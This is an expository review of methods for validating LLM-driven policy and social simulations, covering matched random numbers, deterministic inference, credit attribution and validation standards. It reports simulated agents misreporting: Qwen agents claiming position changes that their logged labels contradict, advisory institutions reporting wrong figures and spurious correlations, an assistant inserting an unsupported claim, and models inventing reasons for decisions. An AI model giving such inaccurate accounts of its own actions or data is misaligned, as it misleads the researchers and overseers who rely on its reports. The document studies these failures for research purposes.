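Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that reusing the random seed often fails to keep chance events the same between two runs. A typical program draws random numbers in order from one fixed sequence. Suppose a researcher adds a vaccine that does nothing, and the program draws a number to see whether it protects each person. Every later event then gets a different number than it did in the run without the vaccine, so the epidemic changes even though the vaccine had no effect.

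They solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and the event's identity, such as "agent i contacts agent j at time t". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened earlier. Klein and colleagues matched random numbers in a similar way and, in some applications, needed less than a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

Matched runs also let the researcher count directly how often the tax cut was necessary for the recovery. The researcher takes the runs in which the economy recovered with the cut and counts how many have a matched run without the cut in which it did not recover. This works even if the cut sometimes does harm.

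The mayor's simulation should mostly avoid the problem, because it draws one noise value a day no matter how strict the restrictions are. But if a researcher removed the mayor, the program might stop drawing her five memories each week, which could change the later noise values.

The language model is a second source of chance. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to an open Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should always produce the same text (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The lab got 80 different answers because the server's rounding errors depended on how many requests it was handling at once. After the lab changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. SGLang can also repeat answers at higher temperatures by giving each request its own seed (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*,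 2025).

These methods require a model that researchers run themselves. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan used GPT-5 nano through OpenAI's service at a fixed temperature of 1. Their seed therefore fixed the epidemic's noise but not the mayor's decisions. A researcher can still replay the mayor's recorded decisions up to the action in question and let only the later ones vary.

Removing the action changes the prompt, so even a repeatable model's later replies can't be matched exactly to those in the original run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes estimating the chance events behind the original reply and reusing them with the changed prompt. In a network-control task, this predicted the alternative outcome better than rerunning the model.

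### When several agents act at once

The Shapley calculation is easy for two causes, but the computation it needs grows quickly as causes are added. The 18 actions possible in one day of Drinkall's war simulation can be kept or removed in 262,144 combinations, and each combination needs many runs.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reduces the work by sampling the orders at random. Shah tested the method on an artificial system in which two steps had to go wrong together to cause a failure and a third step was irrelevant. The method gave the first two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost none. The shares added up to 0.909, against a correct total of 0.91. This is encouraging, but a three-step system is far simpler than a war between six countries.

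Shah also warns that rerunning the simulation from an early decision can mislead, because every later decision is redone too. An irrelevant first step can seem important only because a decisive later step was also redone. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again would still change the outcome. The outcome was settled at that step, but most of the credit may belong elsewhere. For example, a minister who spent months building a majority may deserve more credit than the legislator who cast the final vote.

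The best example of a rerun among political agents is in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). Le, Bui and colleagues used PolicyCast, a collection of AI policy records and simulations, to study agents representing governments, companies and other groups. They took 121 cases in which one agent had accepted another's proposal for joint action, restarted the recipient from the same state, and changed only what it read about the proposal.

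| What the recipient read | Recipients that took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The proposer's full argument | 35.5% |
| The action, named as an available option | 40.5% |

If the researchers had compared only the first two rows, they would have credited the argument with an increase of about 30 points. The third row suggests that the argument added nothing, although a gain of up to 2.5 points is within the uncertainty. A proposer that wrote "I persuaded them" would probably be wrong, but it could fairly claim to have raised the idea. A rerun therefore has to remove exactly the part of the action that the claim is about.

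In another of their simulations, about US export controls on computer chips, agents played by Qwen2.5-72B reported 13 times that they had changed position. The log records each agent's position as a label, and none of the labels changed. In 12 of the 13 cases, the agent had restated its support for expanding the controls. If another agent claimed credit for persuading them, the claim would fail the second step of the check, and no rerun would be needed.

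### Comparing simulated politics with documents

Some simulations portray real institutions, so researchers can also compare them with historical records. Le and colleagues did this for a 2024 pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing power. The simulated NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. According to the records, six companies made separate commitments to the programme, including $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million from Microsoft. The agents picked real participants but misrepresented the relationship between them.

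This is a different kind of error from a false credit claim. A proposal isn't false just because nobody carried it out in reality, and companies may discuss partnerships that never reach the public record. But if the simulated NVIDIA later claimed that its partnership with Microsoft had launched the programme, the documents would contradict that claim as an account of real events, even if a rerun showed it was true within the simulation.

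Documents need checking too. Le and colleagues had models collect earlier events that might explain each policy, then looked for the supporting quotations in the sources and found them for 289 of 320 events. However, 229 of the events they kept came from analyses published after the policy's date. Such analyses are weaker evidence of what caused the policy, because an analyst writing afterwards may select the events that seem to lead to it.

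### Errors in labelling the claims

A simulation can produce thousands of explanations, so researchers often use a language model to label them. Shah cites a benchmark in which the best method identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore use the model only to identify what each text claims credit for, and rerun the simulation to check whether the claim is true.

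Models can make errors even when extracting claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes using a model to collect causal claims from scientific papers. Of the 43 claims checked against the originals, 16 percent needed correction. The paper also warns that several models may agree because they learned from the same texts, so their agreement shows consistency but not accuracy.

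Human annotators also disagree. Two annotators working with Le and colleagues labelled a policy's effect on an organization as beneficial, harmful, neutral or uncertain, and agreed in 72 percent of cases. When both chose either beneficial or harmful, they agreed 95 percent of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a policy had a clear effect, and seldom about the direction of that effect. Annotators are likely to have the same difficulty with implied credit claims.

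*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how labelling errors can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a simulated minister claims credit in 50 percent of her replies, but half of those claims are only implied, while an analyst claims credit in 30 percent, always directly. A judge that misses implied claims would count 25 percent for the minister and 30 percent for the analyst, making the analyst look more boastful. To catch this, people should label a random sample of replies from each role and compare the judge's errors on the two roles.

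## Whether invented reasons make a simulation invalid

A simulation can forecast fuel prices correctly even if its simulated finance minister makes up her reason for cutting the fuel tax. Whether the made-up reason makes the simulation invalid depends on what the researcher is using it for. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, use a standard from the older modelling literature called operational validity. A model meets this standard if its output is accurate enough for its purpose across the range of situations it is meant to cover.

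### What the simulation is for

A researcher who only wants to forecast outcomes can ignore what the ministers write, as long as the writing doesn't change what they do. But the most interesting forecasts are about policies nobody has tried, so there is no record to compare them with. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, add that testing such predictions in the real world is extremely costly. A researcher may then read the ministers' reasons to judge whether the forecast has a sensible basis, and invented reasons would give false reassurance.

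When a researcher is studying how politicians make decisions, the reasons are part of the data, so invented reasons make the data wrong. Suppose simulated ministers write that they cut taxes because they fear losing the next election, but moving the election date doesn't change the taxes they set. A theory of electoral pressure based on their statements would be wrong even if every tax rate were realistic.

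Other people use simulations to help them think through a question. A civil servant who reads a simulated farmer's objection to a new tax can consider the objection on its merits, whether or not it influenced the model's decision. Factual errors are still a problem, and so is treating the objection as evidence of what real farmers think.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They ask for modest testing when a simulation only suggests ideas, more when it is meant to show why something happens, and the most when it is meant to guide policy.

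### How a false account reaches the results

A reason can affect an action most directly when the model writes the reason earlier in the same reply, and it can do so whether it is true or false, as the housing experiment suggested.

A false account can also affect later decisions if the program feeds it back to the model. Suppose the minister writes in March that her tax cut has revived the economy, and the program pastes this into her April prompt. She now reads her guess as part of the record and may cut the tax again because of it. Drinkall's war simulation avoids this by discarding the reasoning. But remembering interpretations can help. Of the GPT-4 agents that set a meat tax, the only one that met its target had a summary of its earlier outputs in the prompt.

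When agents send each other messages, one agent's false account becomes evidence for another. The effect depends on the message. In Onami and colleagues' simulated parliament, legislators read statements from eight colleagues before voting, and only 1.5 to 5.2 percent of those who had already taken a side then voted differently. Slanted figures from lobbyists, by contrast, had a large effect on the legislators played by Qwen.

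Finally, a false account can mislead the researcher who reads it even if it does not affect the simulated world. Discarding the reasoning between turns does not prevent this, because the researcher can still read it in the log.

### Simulated institutions that misread their figures

*InsNet-CRAFTY v1.0* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the meat-tax study's team, describes a simulation in which several language models advise one another. It connects the same land-use model to a network of seven institutions, played by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. A high-level institution, loosely based on the European Commission, sets targets for meat production and protected land and divides a budget between an agricultural and an environmental institution. Those two institutions advise it, as do an environmental pressure group, an association of land users, a law consultant,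 and a "research supplier" that analyses the land-use data.

The run covers 2016 to 2076. The language models write only once every ten years, when the high-level institution makes its decisions. In between, the agricultural and environmental institutions adjust their policies every two years by applying programmed rules to the actual land-use figures.

In 2076, the environmental institution reported that 13.44 percent of the land was protected, against a target of 17.40 percent. The correct figures were 25.14 and 30.17 percent. The institution had averaged each series over time instead of using the latest value, which made both figures too low because the series had been rising for decades.

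Zeng and colleagues note that the error didn't change the conclusion that protected areas needed to expand. Averaging lowered both the protected area and the target, so the gap between them only shrank from 5.0 to 4.0 percentage points. If the institution had averaged the protected area but reported the current target, the gap would have looked more than three times its actual size. The example also comes from the last year of the run, so the error had almost no time to affect anything.

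Mistaking a correlation for cause and effect did more harm. The environmental institution and the research supplier both told the high-level institution that protected land was positively correlated with a budget surplus. Protected land had grown because the high-level institution kept raising the target, and the surplus had grown because the environmental institution kept getting more money than it needed. Taxes and oversupply had risen together in a similar way in the meat-tax study. The surplus came from overfunding, but the correlation made it look like a benefit of protecting more land.

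The agricultural institution was already short of money before 2026, but from 2026 to 2045 it received 40 percent of the budget while the environmental institution received 60 percent. The agricultural institution received the larger share in only 20 years of the run, and its shortage worsened.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the misleading claims about correlation, but they mention other possible causes. The pressure group's urgent warnings outweighed the land users' economic arguments, possibly because of the models' training data. The researchers had also assumed the cost of each policy without matching it to real budgets. Measuring how much the false claims contributed would require rerunning the simulation with advisers that report the figures correctly.

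### Whether the network absorbs its errors

Despite the budget problem, Zeng and colleagues argue that the network tolerates errors well. They call this "paradoxical robustness", because adding agents makes mistakes more likely but also makes each mistake matter less. A new adviser can pass its errors on to others, but no adviser decides alone, and the high-level institution looks for compromises and changes policy in small steps. When the research supplier failed to produce an analysis in 2066, the lobbyists used general arguments instead and the simulation continued.

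The paper defines robustness only as the system's ability to keep functioning despite errors. It distinguishes this from statistical robustness, which would require testing how the results change with the set-up. The network kept functioning but misallocated money for decades, so a system can be robust in this sense and still produce a poor result.

The idea that many advisers dilute each error depends on their making different errors. Suppose the high-level institution simply averages the recommendations of n advisers, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

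σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

Averaging the estimates of six advisers with independent errors reduces the error variance to about 17 percent of the variance for one adviser. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance is still 58 percent of that for one adviser. If all six make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

Errors in this network are unlikely to be independent, because the lobbyists build their arguments on the research supplier's analysis and the same two language models play all the roles. Two advisers made the same mistake about the budget surplus. The high-level institution also considered all six advisers only in 2036 and 2056, so it often had fewer opinions to balance than the design intended.

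Changing policy in small steps limits the damage from false reports, but it also delays the response to real problems. The agricultural institution repeatedly and correctly reported its shortage, but the high-level institution was slow to act.

A single adviser could also have a large effect. In 2046, one of the lobbyists suggested funding research into the effects of policy. The high-level institution set aside 30 percent of the budget for "other initiatives and programs", which left 70 percent for the two institutions for the next ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that no single agent has enough influence to determine what the network does, although the suggestion wasn't false, so it doesn't show an error spreading.

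Part of the stability probably comes from the program. The rules that expand protected areas use the actual coverage, so the false figure of 13.44 percent never affected them. The models' text could affect the land only through the targets and budgets set once a decade. The program had no similar safeguard for the budget, where the worst result occurred. A researcher could therefore trust this simulation more on how closely protected land follows its target than on how the institutions divide the money.

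Zeng and colleagues also suggest that policy changed in small steps because many institutions had competing interests, as in real politics. The run can't establish this claim about how decisions are made. The high-level institution's role is to balance its advisers' interests, so it might have changed policy slowly even with one lobbyist or none.

### A person passes on a false statement

In a follow-up, *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025), one participant who knew the field of land-use governance watched a run and then took over the role of research supplier in another. An AI assistant helped the participant analyse the data and draft reports for the other institutions.

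The participant's first report inaccurately stated that meat supply had shown "significant fluctuations observed over the years", a phrase the assistant had suggested and the participant had left in. The assistant had no access to the graphs, so it could have detected fluctuations only by calculating a measure such as the standard deviation. In the run without a human player, the model playing the research supplier also repeated the earlier mistake of reporting averages as current values.

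Zeng and colleagues think the false statement probably made little difference to the high-level institution's decision. It is still a useful warning, because the participant was an expert and had the data available. Once the statement was in the report, it also looked like a human expert's judgement, so someone reading the log later would have less reason to question it than if a model had signed it.

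The participant went on to recommend giving more of the budget to agriculture, in a neutral and technical tone.

| Phase | Share for agriculture that the participant recommended | Share that the high-level institution gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 45% |

In the last phase, the environmental pressure group objected that the proposal ignored the urgency of climate change, and the high-level institution moved the budget in the opposite direction. So the network resisted a human expert's advice much as it is supposed to resist errors.

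The participant found this frustrating but wanted to try again with a different approach, such as stressing the bad consequences of ignoring the advice. This is a good result for someone using the simulation to think about how researchers influence policy, whether or not the models gave their real reasons.

The participant also related the experience to real politics, where researchers often have little influence. That may be true, but the simulation is weak evidence for it, because a participant could easily mistake a quirk of the model for a fact about politicians. The participant complained that the high-level institution sometimes seemed to miss the main point of the report. Zeng and colleagues had worried that a model might overlook a person's short text among the long texts of other agents, which is one reason they provided the assistant.

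### Whether flawed reasoning is realistic

Real officials also misread statistics and defend decisions with poor arguments, so some of the models' errors might make a simulation more realistic. Zeng and colleagues partly agree. They count mistakes that resemble human ones as "believable behaviours", and they compare a model's difficulty with long prompts to an official's difficulty with too much information. They accept that it is debatable whether a modeller should rely on a technical limitation to produce such mistakes instead of building them in deliberately.

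A simulation is realistic only if its officials make the mistakes that real officials make, about as often and in similar circumstances. A real official might well confuse correlation with cause, but a ministry responsible for protected land is less likely to report about half the true area because it averaged several decades of data.

Researchers can also use this argument to defend almost any result. Zeng and colleagues treat the slow budget changes as realistic because real governments muddle through. They acknowledge that environmental agencies usually have too little money, whereas theirs had too much, and suggest that the models may have been more rational than real governments about the urgency of conservation. If both agreement and disagreement with reality can count in the simulation's favour, its believability can't show whether it is valid. A researcher would have to decide before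 the run which errors real officials make, then check whether the models make them too.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, considers a more general version of this argument. People's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too, so it may seem unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Wang replies that psychologists treat people's accounts as data whose value depends on how they were obtained, and that models' accounts need the same caution.

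Wang distinguishes between correctly predicting what people choose, writing a believable reason for a choice, and explaining it. A model should be credited with explaining a choice only if there is evidence that its account identifies what produced or shaped that choice. It can do the first two without explaining anything, because it may predict from simple correlations and then add a persuasive story.

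Wang argues that researchers who claim an explanation should say exactly what it is supposed to identify, rule out simpler ways of producing the same text, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the situations they tested. To test a claim that fear of losing an election makes simulated ministers cut taxes, they could move the election date and see whether the taxes change. They could also give the decisions to another model and have it write reasons for them. If those reasons are just as convincing, the first model's convincing reasons are no evidence that it has explained its decisions.

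Even this would show only why the simulated ministers cut taxes. Wang studies human decisions, and an accurate account of a model's computation may still be wrong about people. To learn about real ministers, a researcher also needs evidence that they respond to elections as the simulated ones do.

Some people think this standard is too strict, because an explanation is good enough if it helps someone understand or question a decision. Wang accepts that such explanations are useful and can suggest hypotheses worth testing. That is enough for a civil servant who wants to hear possible objections to a tax, but not for a paper that claims to show why governments adopt it.

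### How researchers judge their simulations

Many published simulations have met only a weak standard of validation. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to simulate human behaviour. Fifteen relied solely on subjective judgement, and 22 used it as their main method. This judgement may come from the researchers, paid online workers or another language model, and it is usually about whether the agents seem believable.

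Invented reasons are especially likely to pass a check that tests whether they are plausible rather than whether they are faithful. A simulation will therefore seem more valid when the model is better at making up reasons.

About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as real social-media data or earlier experiments with people. Larooij and Törnberg point out that these comparisons often tested the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users, showing that the simulated posts read like real ones doesn't help much. Likewise, showing that a simulated minister sounds like a real minister doesn't validate a forecast of her tax policy.

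A simulation that matches a well-known social pattern can also mislead, because the research describing that pattern is probably in the models' training data. A simulated parliament may behave as political scientists expect because the model is repeating what they wrote.

One person classified all the studies in the review, and the search ended in March 2025, so it doesn't cover the simulations of 2026. In an earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg wrote that most of the studies relied on a single run, which they compared to drawing conclusions from a single case.

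Cost is one reason for this, but it needn't always be. The published review gives an example in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, using about 10 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. At the June 2025 prices it gives for a small OpenAI model, one run would cost about $5 and thirty runs about $150. Larger models and longer prompts would cost far more.

### Removing a mechanism instead of asking about it

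Onami and colleagues' *PoliticalSim* can study political decisions without relying on what the agents say about them. The researchers remove one part of the political process, run the simulation again, and see which bills have different outcomes. If party discipline matters, removing it should change the results whatever reasons the legislators give.

| What the researchers removed | Bills whose fate changed |
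|---|---|
| Party discipline | 29% |
| District interests | 20% |
| Committee stage | 18% |
| Interest groups' money and briefings | 17% |
| Interest groups' briefings | 16% |
| Budget negotiations with the bureau | 16% |

Onami and colleagues conclude that party discipline and district interests have the most influence, as political scientists would expect. The evidence for party discipline is stronger, because its figure is well above the rest. The others are between 16 and 20 percent, and the comparison doesn't include reruns with nothing removed. Language models vary from run to run, so the outcomes of some bills would probably have changed anyway. If 15 percent did, most of these figures would be weak evidence of influence.

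The direction of the effect also depends on the model. With party discipline in place, the share of bills that became law was 20.1 percentage points higher for Gemma and 18.0 points higher for gpt-oss-20b, but 11.6 points lower for Qwen and 3.0 points lower for Llama. The average, a rise of 5.9 points, is not close to the result for any of them. A researcher could have concluded that party discipline helps governments pass laws or that it hinders them, depending on whether they had used only Gemma or only Qwen.

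Removing a mechanism therefore shows whether it matters in a particular simulation, which the legislators' statements can't show, but it doesn't establish that real parliaments work the same way. When the researchers simulated real elections in seven countries, their best model, gpt-oss-20b, correctly predicted which party won the most seats in only two. It was better at ranking the parties, with a correlation above 0.6 in four countries.

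Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can also have large effects. Ye and colleagues had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same strategic character in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With 30 runs for each version, the choice of format changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

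A model playing such a game might say it cooperated to build trust, even though it would have betrayed its partner if the same description had been presented in a table. Removing party discipline also changes the prompt's wording, so researchers should check that the result holds when the prompt is reworded.

### Keeping facts apart from interpretations

Modellers can block some of the ways false accounts spread. The program should give each agent the current figures directly and store them separately from what other agents have written about them. In the network of institutions, the high-level institution would then have seen the program's figure for protected land, 25.14 percent, next to the environmental institution's claim of 13.44. The program could also calculate correlations and warn when two series merely rise together.

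Interpretations can stay in the memory if each is labeled with its author and date. "In March, the minister wrote that her tax cut had revived the economy" is a true record even if the minister was wrong. Without the label, her opinion would be stored as a fact about the economy. An AI assistant's interface could mark the sentences the assistant wrote and show the calculation behind each statement about the data. With such an interface, the participant would have seen that no calculation supported the "significant fluctuations".

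Zeng and colleagues recommend that researchers record errors while the simulation runs and report how often they occur. They suggest that an error rate of 5 percent might be tolerable among 1,000 agents if it doesn't affect the overall pattern. In a small network, the same rate is more serious. If each of six advisers has an independent 5 percent chance of making an error, the chance of at least one error in a round is

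1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent,

and over six rounds it is about 84 percent. Researchers should therefore also report which agent made each error, who received it and whether a decision followed from it. A mistake in a message that nobody used matters less than one in the only report the budget-holder read.

Rerunning the simulation with a false account corrected would show how much that account mattered. Researchers should also rerun it with a few accurate reports replaced by false ones. If the budget stays the same in both cases, the institution that sets it is probably ignoring its advisers, and the simulation's tolerance of errors is not a strength.
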